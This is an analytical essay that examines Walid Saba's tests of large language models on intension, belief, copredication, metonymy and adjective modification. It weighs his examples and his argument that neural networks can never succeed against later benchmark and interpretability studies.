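# Walid Saba's tests of whether large language models understand language

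## What Saba claims and how he tests it

Walid Saba is a computer scientist who works on getting machines to understand ordinary language. In 2023 and 2024 he published a series of papers and blog posts in which he gave ChatGPT and similar systems a sentence or two and asked what the words meant, such as which noun an adjective describes or whom "he" refers to. He judged the answers he published to be wrong. He concluded that these systems do not understand language and, because of their architecture, never will.

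Saba tests large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Training also gives each word a list of numbers, called its vector, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Saba's example, in the Institute for Experiential AI's *What Are Large Language Models?* (2024), is "apple" and "orange". To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. A product like ChatGPT adds other software to the LLM, for instance to keep track of the conversation, and Saba warns against confusing the chatbot with the LLM inside it.

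### From dismissal to qualified admiration

Saba comes from the symbolic side of AI, where researchers write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules. A symbolic program can store the facts that an apple is a fruit and a fruit is a plant, and a person can look up where they are stored. A neural network has no such place, and Saba told Lynch (2023), in *EAI Researcher*, that nobody can go to the network and point at a person's age.

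Saba's criticism of statistical methods is older than ChatGPT. In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, a 2021 essay in The Gradient, he called building ever larger language models futile. The essay centers on what he calls the "missing text phenomenon", in which speakers leave out whatever they expect listeners to know already. For example, a waiter who says that the corner table wants another beer means the people sitting at it. Saba argued that machines cannot restore what the speaker left out because they lack this shared knowledge. He also gave what he presented as a formal proof that machine learning and language understanding contradict each other, since learning from data is a kind of compression and understanding is decompression. The proof looks weak because it treats a speaker's omission of background knowledge as the same kind of compression that a learning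 algorithm applies to its training data. Nothing in the mathematics stops the compressed data from containing that background knowledge.

Saba appeared on a podcast about two weeks after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The episode notes, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why machines will never rule the world* (2022), list a chapter whose title refers to his "change of heart" about LLMs. According to the notes, he admired how much these systems had learned about language from text alone. He thought that a team of the leading figures in symbolic AI and formal semantics, even with a thousand bright engineers, could not have built anything as competent. He still doubted how far the success went. By June 2023 he was a senior research scientist at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, where he wrote all the tests discussed here.

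Saba's view of the method had changed by August 2023, when *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (Saba, 2023) described LLMs as a successful "bottom-up reverse engineering of language at scale". Bottom-up means starting from how people actually use words and working back to the regularities. In his view, decades of top-down work, which started from a theory of grammar or of the world, had failed because there were no agreed principles to start from. He credits the success entirely to the bottom-up strategy and not to the neural network. He says the network ends up with a statistical model of regularities in text, which he distinguishes from a model of language. Its knowledge is spread across weights that have no meaning individually, so no one can trace how it reached an answer.

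Saba proposes using the same strategy with symbols. He would collect everything people can sensibly say of each noun (an apple, but not a Thursday, can be delicious), then use the overlaps to work out which kinds of thing there are. To gather such data, he asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to fill in blanks in sentences about books. It gave sensible answers: a book can influence, inspire or educate people, and a person can translate or refute one. Saba calls this ironic and explains that LLMs are good at predicting a missing word. The result is still a little awkward for him, because knowing what can sensibly be said of what is a large part of the common sense he finds missing elsewhere.

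### The reverse test

In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, Saba (2024) defines understanding a text as building a mental model of the situation it describes and drawing the right inferences from it, including from what the text leaves implicit. Question-and-answer tests can check only the inferences. Saba treats a wrong inference as a sign that the mental model is missing.

Most evaluations ask an LLM to produce text, which LLMs are designed to do very well, so Saba's reverse test instead gives the model a short text and asks what it has understood. He described the test in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. There he gave ChatGPT a sentence about Barcelona and asked it to list its "entities and relations" in the notation of Prolog, a programming language made of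 facts and rules.

The formal notation matters to Saba because he distinguishes between subjective and objective tasks. Summarizing an article is subjective because there is no single right summary, so any grade is partly a matter of taste. Writing a database query is objective. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (Saba, 2023) gives the example of a manager who asks how many salespeople in the Chicago branch are now on vacation. A program has to turn that question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and if it gets any part of the meaning wrong, it will probably return the wrong number. Saba says that this task and extracting facts from free text both have "zero degrees of freedom".

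In *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models*, Saba generalises the point, arguing that translation from one informal language to another (English to French, or English to shorter English) is subjective, while translation between English and a formal language is objective. He adds that all current benchmarks for LLMs use subjective tasks. This was already untrue when he wrote it, because Spider, a widely used benchmark that pairs English questions with SQL queries, dates from 2018.

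The distinction seems sound for SQL, where anyone can run the query and check the result. It applies less well to extracting facts, because two competent engineers could draw different diagrams of the same sentence, one with a single node for "Barcelona" and the other with separate nodes for the city, the football club and the citizens. Which is better depends on what questions people will later use the diagram to answer. Saba partly anticipates this in the July 2024 paper, where he grants that some readers may not see the point of such subtle errors, but answers that a system that records facts wrongly will give wrong answers once it combines them.

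### The texts and what is in them

The September 2023 paper has the fullest set of printed exchanges, with twelve prompts and the model's replies. Eight of the prompts are direct questions about part of a sentence, such as "What does 'it' refer to here?" or "How many states are we referring to here?" Three are about whether one expression can replace another. Only the remaining prompt, a request for a list of entities with their types, comes near the formal output that Saba calls the objective test, and none of the twelve involves SQL. The other eleven are English questions with English answers, and Saba decides which answers are right.

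The two magazine posts are undated. An index page of Communications of the ACM shows *Let's Be Objective* next to a news item that describes ChatGPT as less than a year old, which suggests late 2023. The *Colorless Green* post mentions Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April 2024, and the magazine's front page listed the post by 20 May. *Colorless Green* prints one full exchange on language, whereas *Let's Be Objective* prints no model output and reports that LLMs "in all their variations" fail. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (Saba, 2024), a paper from June, gives three prompts word for word and describes the replies.

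The largest collection of test items is in the paper Saba posted on 29 July 2024. It has 31 slots for items across six phenomena. Saba revised the paper on 2 August 2024, and that revision was still the latest version in January 2026.

| Phenomenon | What the model has to notice | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Intension | Two names for one thing are not always interchangeable | 5 |
| Knowledge and belief | A person need not know every fact about someone they know | 5 |
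| Copredication | One word can speak of several kinds of thing at once | 5 |
| Nominal modification | An adjective may not describe the noun it stands next to | 6 |
| Metonymy | A word can refer to something related to what it names | 5 |
| Reference resolution | Common sense often settles whom a pronoun stands for | 5 |

The number of distinct items may be a little lower, because Saba's comments on a football match between Australia and Canada and on an expert in classical Italian music each appear twice, word for word. The paper is unfinished. Saba promises five more groups of tests, including one on quantifier scope (how words like "every" and "a" interact), so his evidence on that phenomenon is the handful of examples from 2023. The last two sections, one of them on how LLMs could help reach real understanding, contain only the words "To be written."

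### What the design can support

Saba's papers do not make clear exactly which models he tested. He attributes the two exchanges in the August 2023 paper to GPT-4. In the September paper he labels the replies "LLM" and mentions GPT once in passing, and in the running text of the July 2024 paper he names no tested model. He is most specific in the June 2024 paper, where he reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 "performed best" of several LLMs and gives the public chat websites as their source. He reports no version numbers or settings, so anyone repeating the tests would not know which systems to use. Companies update those websites without much notice, and the websites serve chatbots, which Saba himself distinguishes as more than the bare LLM.

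Saba shows one reply for each test item. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next, and one reply isn't enough to tell whether a model always fails or fails one time in five. Saba gives no success rates, though some of his remarks suggest that the models sometimes passed. In the September 2023 paper he writes that LLMs "failed most of these tests" on quantifier scope, but all three exchanges he prints there are failures.

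Saba himself supplies the reference answers, the ones he counts as correct. He often supports them with claims about what "most speakers would choose" or what "all competent speakers would immediately infer". A survey could check these claims fairly easily, but he reports none. This hardly matters for some items, since few readers would dispute his answers, but it matters a lot for others. If ordinary readers split evenly on a sentence, a model that picks the reading Saba rejects has not shown a failure to understand.

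A 2024 study by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, uses a fuller version of Saba's design. Like Saba, the researchers gave models a short text and asked a question about it. But they put each question to seven models several times, both in a setting that allowed only one-word answers and in one that allowed longer answers, and they put the same questions to 400 people. This produced 26,680 data points. As a group, the models scored at about chance, and they often changed their answers when asked again. The best model, GPT-4, got 83% correct, while people averaged 89%.

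There is decent evidence that LLMs of that period read short texts less reliably than people do, with a modest gap for the best of them and a wide one for the rest. All seven models are now well out of date. The study also doesn't show that Saba's reference answers are correct, since its texts use common constructions and mostly don't involve his puzzles. People missed about one question in nine even on plain sentences, so they may not agree on Saba's trickier ones.

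Saba does not discuss repeated sampling, but his position implies a reply. In the September 2023 paper he says that LLMs will always fail in these contexts "regardless of scale and the specific details of the neural model". For intension, for example, his reason is that neural networks handle only the values of expressions. If that is right, the printed exchanges illustrate a limit he has established on other grounds, and they don't need a success rate to do so. But this reply depends entirely on the theoretical argument, so the tests add little evidence of their own. It also makes the successes he does not show more important. A model that fails most of the time fits the theory only if its right answers are luck, and to find that out someone would have to ask the same question many times, in many wordings, and count the right answers.

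## Swapping names for the same thing: intension, knowledge and belief

Saba's theory makes its clearest prediction about replacing one name with another name for the same thing. Usually a true sentence stays true after the swap. If Madrid is sunny, for example, the capital of Spain is sunny. But the swap makes some true sentences false, and Saba thinks LLMs cannot tell which ones.

The extension of an expression is the thing or value it picks out. Its intension is what else it conveys about that thing. Saba defines the intension as the set of all properties that people can ascribe to the thing, and illustrates it with 2 × (3 + 4) and 6 + 8. Both have the extension 14, but the first contains two operators and the second only one. The illustration doesn't quite fit the definition, because the operators belong to the expressions and not to the number 14. The distinction goes back to the logician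 Gottlob Frege. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) describes Frege's version of intension as the concept or procedure that determines what an expression refers to. That fits the example better, since the two expressions are different procedures with the same result.

Saba's best illustration contrasts "2 + 3" with "the number of UN countries with veto power". Both equal 5. The sentence "It will always be the case that 2 + 3 is 5" is true, but replacing "2 + 3" with "the number of UN countries with veto power" may make it false, because the UN could give another country a veto or take one away. The words "it will always be the case that" create an intensional context, where swapping two names for the same thing can make a true sentence false.

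Many semanticists define an intension more narrowly, as a rule that gives an expression's extension in every possible situation. By that definition "2 + 3" and "5" have the same intension, because they refer to the same number in every situation. Yet a child who has never heard of square roots can know that 7 + 9 is 16 without knowing that it is √256. Swapping expressions can therefore make a sentence about knowledge or belief false, even when the same swap would be safe in a sentence with "always". Knowing, believing and hoping are propositional attitudes, which are mental states towards a statement.

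Reports of attitudes often have two readings. Kamath and Bradford, in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, use the example "Lilo believes an alien is on the loose". On the de re reading ("about the thing"), Lilo has a belief about a particular creature, which is in fact an alien, whether or not Lilo knows that. On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), Lilo believes that some alien or other is loose, and there may be no aliens at all. In logical notation, slightly simplified:

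- De re: ∃x [x is an alien, and ∀w (if w fits Lilo's beliefs, x is on the loose in w)]
- De dicto: ∀w (if w fits Lilo's beliefs, ∃x [x is an alien in w and x is on the loose in w])

Here ∃x means "there is an x", and ∀w means "for every way w the world could be". The only difference is whether "alien" describes the creature as it really is or as Lilo takes it to be. A speaker can swap names freely on a de re reading but not on a de dicto reading. Many of Saba's reference answers depend on which reading the reader chooses.

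### Which of Saba's answers are right

In the September 2023 paper, Saba pointed out that the square root of 256 equals 16 and asked whether he could replace one with the other in "I saw Mary teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16". The model answered yes, because the statement "would still be accurate". The sum would still be correct, but the report of Mary's lesson would not, since most readers would take the new sentence to mean that the lesson involved square roots. Saba is right here, although he didn't specify in his question whether the sum or the report had to stay true.

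The model did worse on "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". It accepted the swap and produced "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid", which is clearly wrong. It also replaced the wrong phrase. Its answer described putting "the capital of Spain" in place of "Madrid", but it did the reverse.

Saba gives another example in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on BLOG@CACM. Guimarães is Portugal's ancient capital. If John wonders where Portugal's ancient capital is, it doesn't follow that he wonders where Guimarães is. He may be able to find Guimarães on a map without knowing that it was ever the capital. A report of what someone wants to know normally gives the question as that person would ask it, so changing the name changes the question.

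In an example from the July 2024 paper, Sara believes everything Galileo says, and the model inferred that she knows that Mars rotates on its axis. Saba objects that Sara may not know that "the red planet" is Mars, and that believing Galileo is not the same as knowing. The second objection is better, because knowledge requires more than a true belief, and believing whatever one man says doesn't obviously meet that requirement. But Saba's further claim that Sara can at most believe that Mars rotates is too strong, because people learn most of what they know about planets by trusting someone reliable. The first objection holds only if the belief is read de dicto, since Sara can believe de re of Mars that it rotates without knowing its name.

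Saba is also right about an item in which John knows the rules for interns and Mary is an intern. John cannot apply the rules to Mary without knowing that she is an intern.

John knows Maria, and Maria is a talented dancer. The model concludes that John knows a dancer, and Saba is wrong to mark this as an error. "Know" has two uses in English, for which French and German have separate verbs: knowing that something is true, and being acquainted with someone. Only the first is a propositional attitude. *Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions* (2025) gives two features of intensional verbs such as "seek". The object need not exist (Ponce de León searched for the Fountain of Youth), and swapping names for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Knowing a person has neither feature. John cannot know Maria unless she exists, and if Maria is the woman upstairs, then John knows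 the woman upstairs, even if he has no idea where Maria lives.

Saba writes that we cannot conclude that John "(is aware that he actually) knows a dancer". The words in brackets change the question from whether John knows a dancer to whether he is aware that he does. Saba makes the same mistake with Clara, a cellist who is also a talented teacher, when he says that John should not confirm knowing any talented teachers. What John would say if asked depends on what he has been able to find out about Clara, but he can know a talented teacher without being aware that she is one.

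Some of the items on intension have a similar problem. In the 2024 version of the Madrid example, Mary tells friends something about Madrid, and Saba holds that she tells them nothing about the capital of Spain. But telling someone about Madrid is telling them about the capital of Spain, even if neither the speaker nor the audience knows that Madrid is the capital. Likewise, a film about Billy the Kid is a film about William H. Bonney, since both names refer to the same outlaw.

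There is some evidence that ordinary speakers favor Saba's reading where both are available. Kamath and Bradford cite a 2021 experiment by Zhang and Davidson, in which English speakers accepted de dicto readings more robustly than de re ones. This supports Saba on sentences about belief and desire, but not on the Maria example, because "John knows a dancer" doesn't report a belief.

### The argument for "never"

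Saba's claim that networks will always fail rests on an argument about how they work, which he gives in both the 2023 paper and the BLOG@CACM post. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A neural network computes only with numerical values.
2. For a system that works by value, two expressions that refer to the same object are always interchangeable.
3. In an intensional context they are not interchangeable.
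4. So neural networks must fail in intensional contexts, whatever their size, design or training text.

The first premise is true, but it is equally true of the symbolic programs Saba prefers, since a computer stores every symbol as a number. The second premise is flawed because it uses "value" in two senses. In semantics, the value of "Guimarães" is a city. In a network, the values are vectors that the network computes from text, not the things the words refer to. "Guimarães" and "the ancient capital of Portugal" are different strings of words, so the network starts with different vectors for them. Training may teach it to connect the two, but the arithmetic does not make them equal.

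Models often fail to treat two names as interchangeable when they should. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using different names for the same person or thing. One older model, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changing a name's spelling did little harm, but using an alias or abbreviation often changed whether the answer was right. How often a thing appeared in the training text under all its names helped predict accuracy, beyond the frequency of the particular name, so the names were not wholly independent. The failures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must treat names for one object as interchangeable. But they don't show that models can tell when names should not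 be swapped, since a model may also keep two names apart because it hasn't learned that they refer to the same thing.

A better test of the conclusion is whether a network can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked inside models given texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied a small slice of a model's internal state from one text into another and watched how the answer changed. One slice carried the color, and copying it changed answers about reality roughly as much as answers about Anna's belief. Other slices, at the point where the question appears, controlled whether the model answered with the believed color or the real one. They found this arrangement in the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 model families.

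A related ability, working out what a character believes from what the character saw, appeared between 3 billion and 7 billion weights. This is a difficulty for Saba's claim that the limits are not a matter of scale. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that the same kind of switch also serves fiction, the past and hypothetical situations. Their experiments vary an object's color, not its name, so they don't test Saba's swaps. But they do show a network representing a belief separately from a fact, which is most of what Saba argues it cannot do.

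Results on de re and de dicto readings also count against the "by value" picture. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) used sentences like "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German". The pope was Benedict in 2010 and Francis in 2023. Since people don't change their native language, the sentence must be about Benedict, which is the de dicto reading. Other sentences required the de re reading, about whoever held the position at the time of speaking. The prompt supplied all the facts, and the model chose between two interpretations.

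The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 83.2% right when told to reason step by step, including 99% of the de dicto cases and 67% of the de re ones. When it had to answer before explaining, it got every de dicto case right but only about 20% of the de re cases. A system that replaced each description with the object it currently refers to would make the opposite mistake, which suggests that GPT-4 wasn't simply doing that. However, these sentences involve time rather than belief, and all the models are now old.

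Kamath and Bradford found partial sensitivity in a still older network, a version of RoBERTa. They gave it sentences such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing", followed by "I met" and a pronoun, and compared how strongly it linked the pronoun to Mary and to the dentist. If the dentist exists only in Mary's beliefs, the speaker cannot have met them. RoBERTa correctly favoured Mary more after verbs like "believe" than after verbs like "see". Changing "a dentist" to "that dentist" also had the right effect, but RoBERTa did not capture how this change interacts with the choice of verb. "That dentist" should refer to a real dentist even after "believe".

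The Evelo paper also reports scores on an "intensional" task, but it uses the word differently. In the Personal Relation Task, a model reads who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child. The extensional task is to name the person a phrase refers to, such as Amber's parent's friend. The intensional task is to write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). Five models averaged 95.0% on the formulas and 79.8% on naming the person, while people did better at naming the person. The 95% doesn't answer Saba, because the task doesn't test whether one name can safely be swapped for another. Still, it is odd for a "purely extensional" system to be better at writing out the structure of a phrase than at finding what it refers to.

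### Symbolic variables and mathematical proof

Saba's wider premise is that neural networks cannot reason with quantified symbolic variables, letters that stand for any object of some kind in statements about "all" or "some". In the BLOG@CACM post he imagines two robots working out 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication that hold for all numbers m and n, while the other has learned from many examples and looks for the most similar one. He says only the first can explain its answer or deal reliably with unfamiliar sums. He concludes that LLMs will never manage high-level reasoning.

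Mathematical proof is a severe test of this. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each model solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

Problem 3, which both models solved, concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest number c such that f(n) is at most c × n for every such function and every n. The answer is 4. A proof has to show that 4 is large enough for all these functions and that at least one of them rules out any smaller number. Olympiad problems are new each year, so the models could not simply copy the answer to the most similar example.

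A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved three Olympiad problems using Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic.

Saba has a reply, since he accepts neural networks as one module among many, with others doing deduction and planning. Lean is a symbolic program, so AlphaProof is partly symbolic, and its success could count in favor of his design. This is a fair point about reliability, because a checker can reject bad steps that a model would otherwise let through. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Lean doesn't supply the idea or write the argument. A model that could not handle variables would produce almost nothing that Lean could accept. The reply also doesn't apply to the 2025 proofs, which the models wrote without Lean. Saba can therefore still claim that networks benefit from symbolic tools, but not that they cannot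 reason with variables at all. The proofs are not direct evidence about how models handle words like "believes".

### Measured performance on belief and knowledge

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Saba's items on newer models, so the evidence on whether the failures persist is indirect. The largest set of measurements comes from KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues used it to test 24 models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes whether or not p is true. Suzgun and colleagues did not insist on a single answer where the right one was open to dispute, as when someone claims to "know" something false and asks whether it is true.

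The latest version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, said in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that even models designed for reasoning had trouble.

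This apparent support for Saba weakens when the believer is someone other than the user. With "Mary believes that p", the loss of accuracy on false beliefs was 15.5% for older models and only 1.6% for newer ones. If the architecture could not represent beliefs, it should make no difference whether the believer is Mary or the user. Saba's believers are John, Mary and Sara, so the third-person result is the closer match to his tests. The third-person test is easier than his, though, because the model only has to repeat a belief that the text explicitly states.

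In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the cause of the first-person failure. They gave 10 models with downloadable weights, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, the same task in 18 phrasings. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", and it reversed with "I seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The models answered 25.1% of the false-claim questions correctly when their written reasoning included a check of whether the claim was true, and 75.8% when it did not.

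They then added an instruction not to fact-check. Across four phrasings ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models mostly can do the task but judge whether the claim is true instead. The model that approved SQRT(256) because the sum was still accurate may have made the same mistake. A single instruction could not repair a limit built into neural networks, but 80.7% is still a poor score when the question states the answer.

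Lenci (2024), in *I don't Believe they Reason about Beliefs*, is closer to Saba's view. Lenci put 300 plausible and 300 implausible statements after "know", "believe", "dream", "doubt" and "imagine", and measured the probability Llama-3 8B Instruct assigned to them. "Magnus knows that cars have wings" is implausible, but "Magnus believes that cars have wings" is plausible, since people can believe anything. Lenci concludes that LLMs are unlikely to represent the content of propositional attitudes. This conclusion rests partly on one small model, and on a measure that doesn't separate whether a sentence makes sense from how likely people are to write it. The sentence about Magnus's belief makes sense, but it is still surprising to read. The experiments by Steele and colleagues, on models of about the same size, are more direct evidence and support the opposite conclusion.

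Newer models do much better on false-belief tasks, which test whether a reader can follow a character who is mistaken about the facts. The statistics in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) imply that GPT-5 got about 80% right, human participants 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48%, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku none. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and the human participants was not statistically significant. These models are all neural networks, so a limit common to neural networks can't easily explain scores that range from zero to 80%.

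A model can get high scores of this kind and still make the mistake Saba describes in the intern example. *OmniToM* (2026) had models answer questions about a story and also list who knows and believes what in it. In some cases a model answered every question correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. Models scored between 56% and 75% on working out who had access to which facts.

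## One word for several things: copredication, metonymy and adjectives

Copredication is using one word once to speak of several kinds of thing. Collins (2023), in *Copredication as Illusion*, gives the example "Lunch was delicious, but lasted all afternoon", where the food was delicious and the event lasted all afternoon. The reader has to match each description with the right thing.

In metonymy, a speaker names one thing to refer to a related one. A passenger who calls a taxi friendly means the driver, and the listener has to work out the connection. Metonymy and copredication overlap. Using "Barcelona" for a football team is metonymy, and it becomes copredication if the same use of the word also refers to the city. Saba's sorting is a little arbitrary. His July 2024 paper lists a borrowed copy of the New York Times that endorses Joe Biden under metonymy, but a discarded newspaper that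 fires a columnist under copredication.

In nominal modification, adjectives or nouns placed before a noun change its meaning. An "ancient philosophy teacher" teaches ancient philosophy, but an "admired philosophy teacher" is a teacher whom people admire. Both phrases have the same word order, so to interpret the first one, the reader has to know that people rarely call teachers ancient.

### Barcelona

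In 2023 Saba gave a model a sentence in which the city of Barcelona celebrated a win over Real Madrid and was about to vote for independence. He asked it to list the entities "mentioned in this sentence" and their types. The model listed the city of Barcelona (a geographic location), Sunday, Real Madrid (a sports team or organization) and independence. Saba objects that it missed the vote, the football club and the citizens. But he had asked for the entities mentioned, and the sentence doesn't mention the club, since its subject is "the city of Barcelona".

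The prompt in the Communications of the ACM post is better, because it asks for the entities and relations "implicit" in a similar text. It also asks for a formal notation such as Prolog. ChatGPT's answer included these facts:

- `city(barcelona1)`: barcelona1 is a city.
- `won_over(barcelona1, real_madrid1)`: barcelona1 beat Real Madrid.
- `celebrating(barcelona1, celebration_win1)`: barcelona1 is celebrating the win.
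- `preparing_for(barcelona1, preparation_vote1)`: barcelona1 is preparing for the vote.

Saba objects that ChatGPT has made a geographic location win a football match, celebrate and get ready to vote. He wants separate entities for the city, the club and the citizens. A version that met his objection would add something like `team(fc_barcelona)` as the winner, and a third symbol for the citizens, who celebrate and get ready to vote. The difference could matter in practice, because a program that searched ChatGPT's facts for football teams that have beaten Real Madrid would find none, while a search for cities that have beaten Real Madrid would return Barcelona.

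The output would make a poor database entry, but that doesn't settle whether ChatGPT misunderstood the text. Short Prolog examples usually give each name one symbol, and ChatGPT may have followed that habit. The output also doesn't specify what kind of thing `real_madrid1` is, which suggests that ChatGPT was keeping the example simple, since it would be strange to conclude that it didn't know Real Madrid was a football team.

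The format may matter in other items too. In the June 2024 paper, Saba reports that failures on a newspaper sentence were "more acute" when he asked for a graph of all the entities and relations. He thinks the graph reveals distinctions that the models miss. The models may also make those distinctions in ordinary English but lose them when they draw graphs.

Saba could help to tell these explanations apart by asking ChatGPT, "Who played against Real Madrid, and who is going to vote?" If it answered that the land and buildings had played, Saba would be right. If it named the club's players and the city's residents, the single symbol would be a flaw in its notation rather than its understanding. Saba could then ask it to rewrite the facts with a different symbol for each kind of thing. The exchange he printed includes no such question.

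Philosophers also dispute what copredication is, as Collins describes in a survey of the positions, so it isn't obvious that three entities is the right answer. Devitt, for example, thinks a single object can have many different kinds of property. On that view, one symbol for Barcelona could be fine, as long as it isn't labeled only as a city. Others think one word can refer to several things, which is closer to Saba's view.

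Collins argues that copredications are literally incoherent, but that speakers don't notice because each part makes sense separately and they can easily construct a sensible message from the whole. Speakers can call a school happy but dilapidated, yet if asked, they would deny that any one thing is both the pupils and the building. If Collins is right, competent speakers also overlook the mismatch until someone asks about it, which is another reason to ask ChatGPT the follow-up question.

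### The newspaper and the omelet

In one of Saba's newspaper items, the speaker says that the newspaper on the table used to be their favorite but "it fired my favorite columnist". Asked what "it" refers to, the model answered "the newspaper on the table in front of me". Saba marks this wrong because a physical newspaper cannot fire anyone. But no other phrase in the text could plausibly match "it", and most people would probably give the same answer.

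In a stronger version of the test, Saba asks the model whether one phrase can replace another. The model answered that "the wet newspaper that fell down off the table" could replace "my favorite newspaper" without changing the meaning. The replacement produces a sentence in which a wet newspaper fired an editor, which most readers would reject.

The omelet item is also sound. A waiter says that "the loud omelet wants another beer", and Saba asks who wants the beer. The model replied that omelets don't have desires or drink beer, and requested more context. Most readers would think of a noisy customer who had ordered an omelet. The reply showed enough common sense to recognize that the literal reading was absurd, but it didn't connect the omelet to a person.

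Larger studies of metonymy give a better idea of how often models fail. *ConMeC* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) collected 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had two people judge whether a particular noun in each was metonymic. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human labels 82.6% of the time, but always answering "no" would have scored about 71%, and GPT-4o found only 59.7% of the metonymies. BERT, a much older and smaller neural network, reached 86.6% after training on part of the dataset, so the architecture doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

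Ghosh and Jiang also found that models identify too many shifts in meaning when a prompt asks about them directly. Given "she browses a newspaper", a model classified "newspaper" as referring to the newspaper's content. Saba says models never distinguish a newspaper from its content, but this model did, in a sentence where the researchers saw no metonymy.

A later study, *MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026), is closer to the Barcelona example, since it mostly concerns places that stand for people, as in "The stadium celebrated joyfully". It tested four models on such sentences and literal versions of them. The F1 scores, which combine how many of the metonymies a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one, were 93.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90.4 for Llama 3.1 70B, 85.4 for Qwen3-30B and 67.3 for GPT-OSS-20B.

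The task was fairly easy, because the literal versions used nouns for people, such as "the fans". A model could do well by answering "yes" whenever a place did something that only people do. But a reader needs roughly the same clue to interpret "Barcelona", and three of the four models used it well. Neither dataset tests whether a model can distinguish two uses of a word that occur at once.

### Can a talk be informed?

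Saba's adjective items are his weakest in this group. He asked what "informed" modifies in "Mary gave a very informed talk to the Cognitive Science Group", and the model's answer was "talk". Saba calls this clearly wrong, arguing that Mary was informed, while a talk is an event with a time and a place. He also holds that "thoughtful" in "thoughtful gift" describes the giver, and that "brilliant" in "Susan made a brilliant acquisition" describes Susan.

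"Modify" is a grammatical term, and the model is right about the grammar. Saba is asking which thing has the property, but even for that question his answers are too strict. English dictionaries give these adjectives senses that apply to things as well as people: an informed decision rests on good information, a thoughtful essay shows careful thought, and a brilliant idea is a very clever one. Aristotle described the same pattern with "healthy", which applies to people and also to things that preserve health or are signs of it. Saba is right that there is a link to a person, since a gift is thoughtful because someone put thought into it, but it doesn't follow that only the giver is thoughtful.

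In the July 2024 paper, Saba adds that nothing can be both timely and brilliant, because activities are timely and people are brilliant. But "the acquisition was brilliant and timely" is normal English.

Moving the adjective to the person can also cause the kind of error Saba warns about elsewhere. When a model describes a dancer called Sara as experienced and talented, he objects that she is experienced and talented only as a dancer. If Sara also teaches, a system might wrongly conclude that she is a talented teacher. By the same reasoning, a system shouldn't record Susan as brilliant just because she once made a brilliant acquisition. Saba's paraphrase, that it was brilliant of Susan to make the acquisition, avoids this problem, but it doesn't rule out that the acquisition was brilliant too.

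Saba's own data also support the view that a talk can be "informed". GPT-4's suggestions for what people can sensibly say of a book included "scholarly", "rigorous" and "analytical", which apply to a book in the same way that "informed" applies to a talk.

"The room needs an articulate corner table" is different, because almost nobody would call a table articulate. Saba wants the model to reject the sentence, and he reports that it attached "articulate" to the table. A good reply would point out that the sentence makes no sense, but an adjective can modify a noun even in a nonsensical sentence. In Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Saba adapts for the title of one of his posts, "green" modifies "ideas". Saba's answer is right if the question is whether the sentence makes sense, but not if the question is which noun the adjective modifies.

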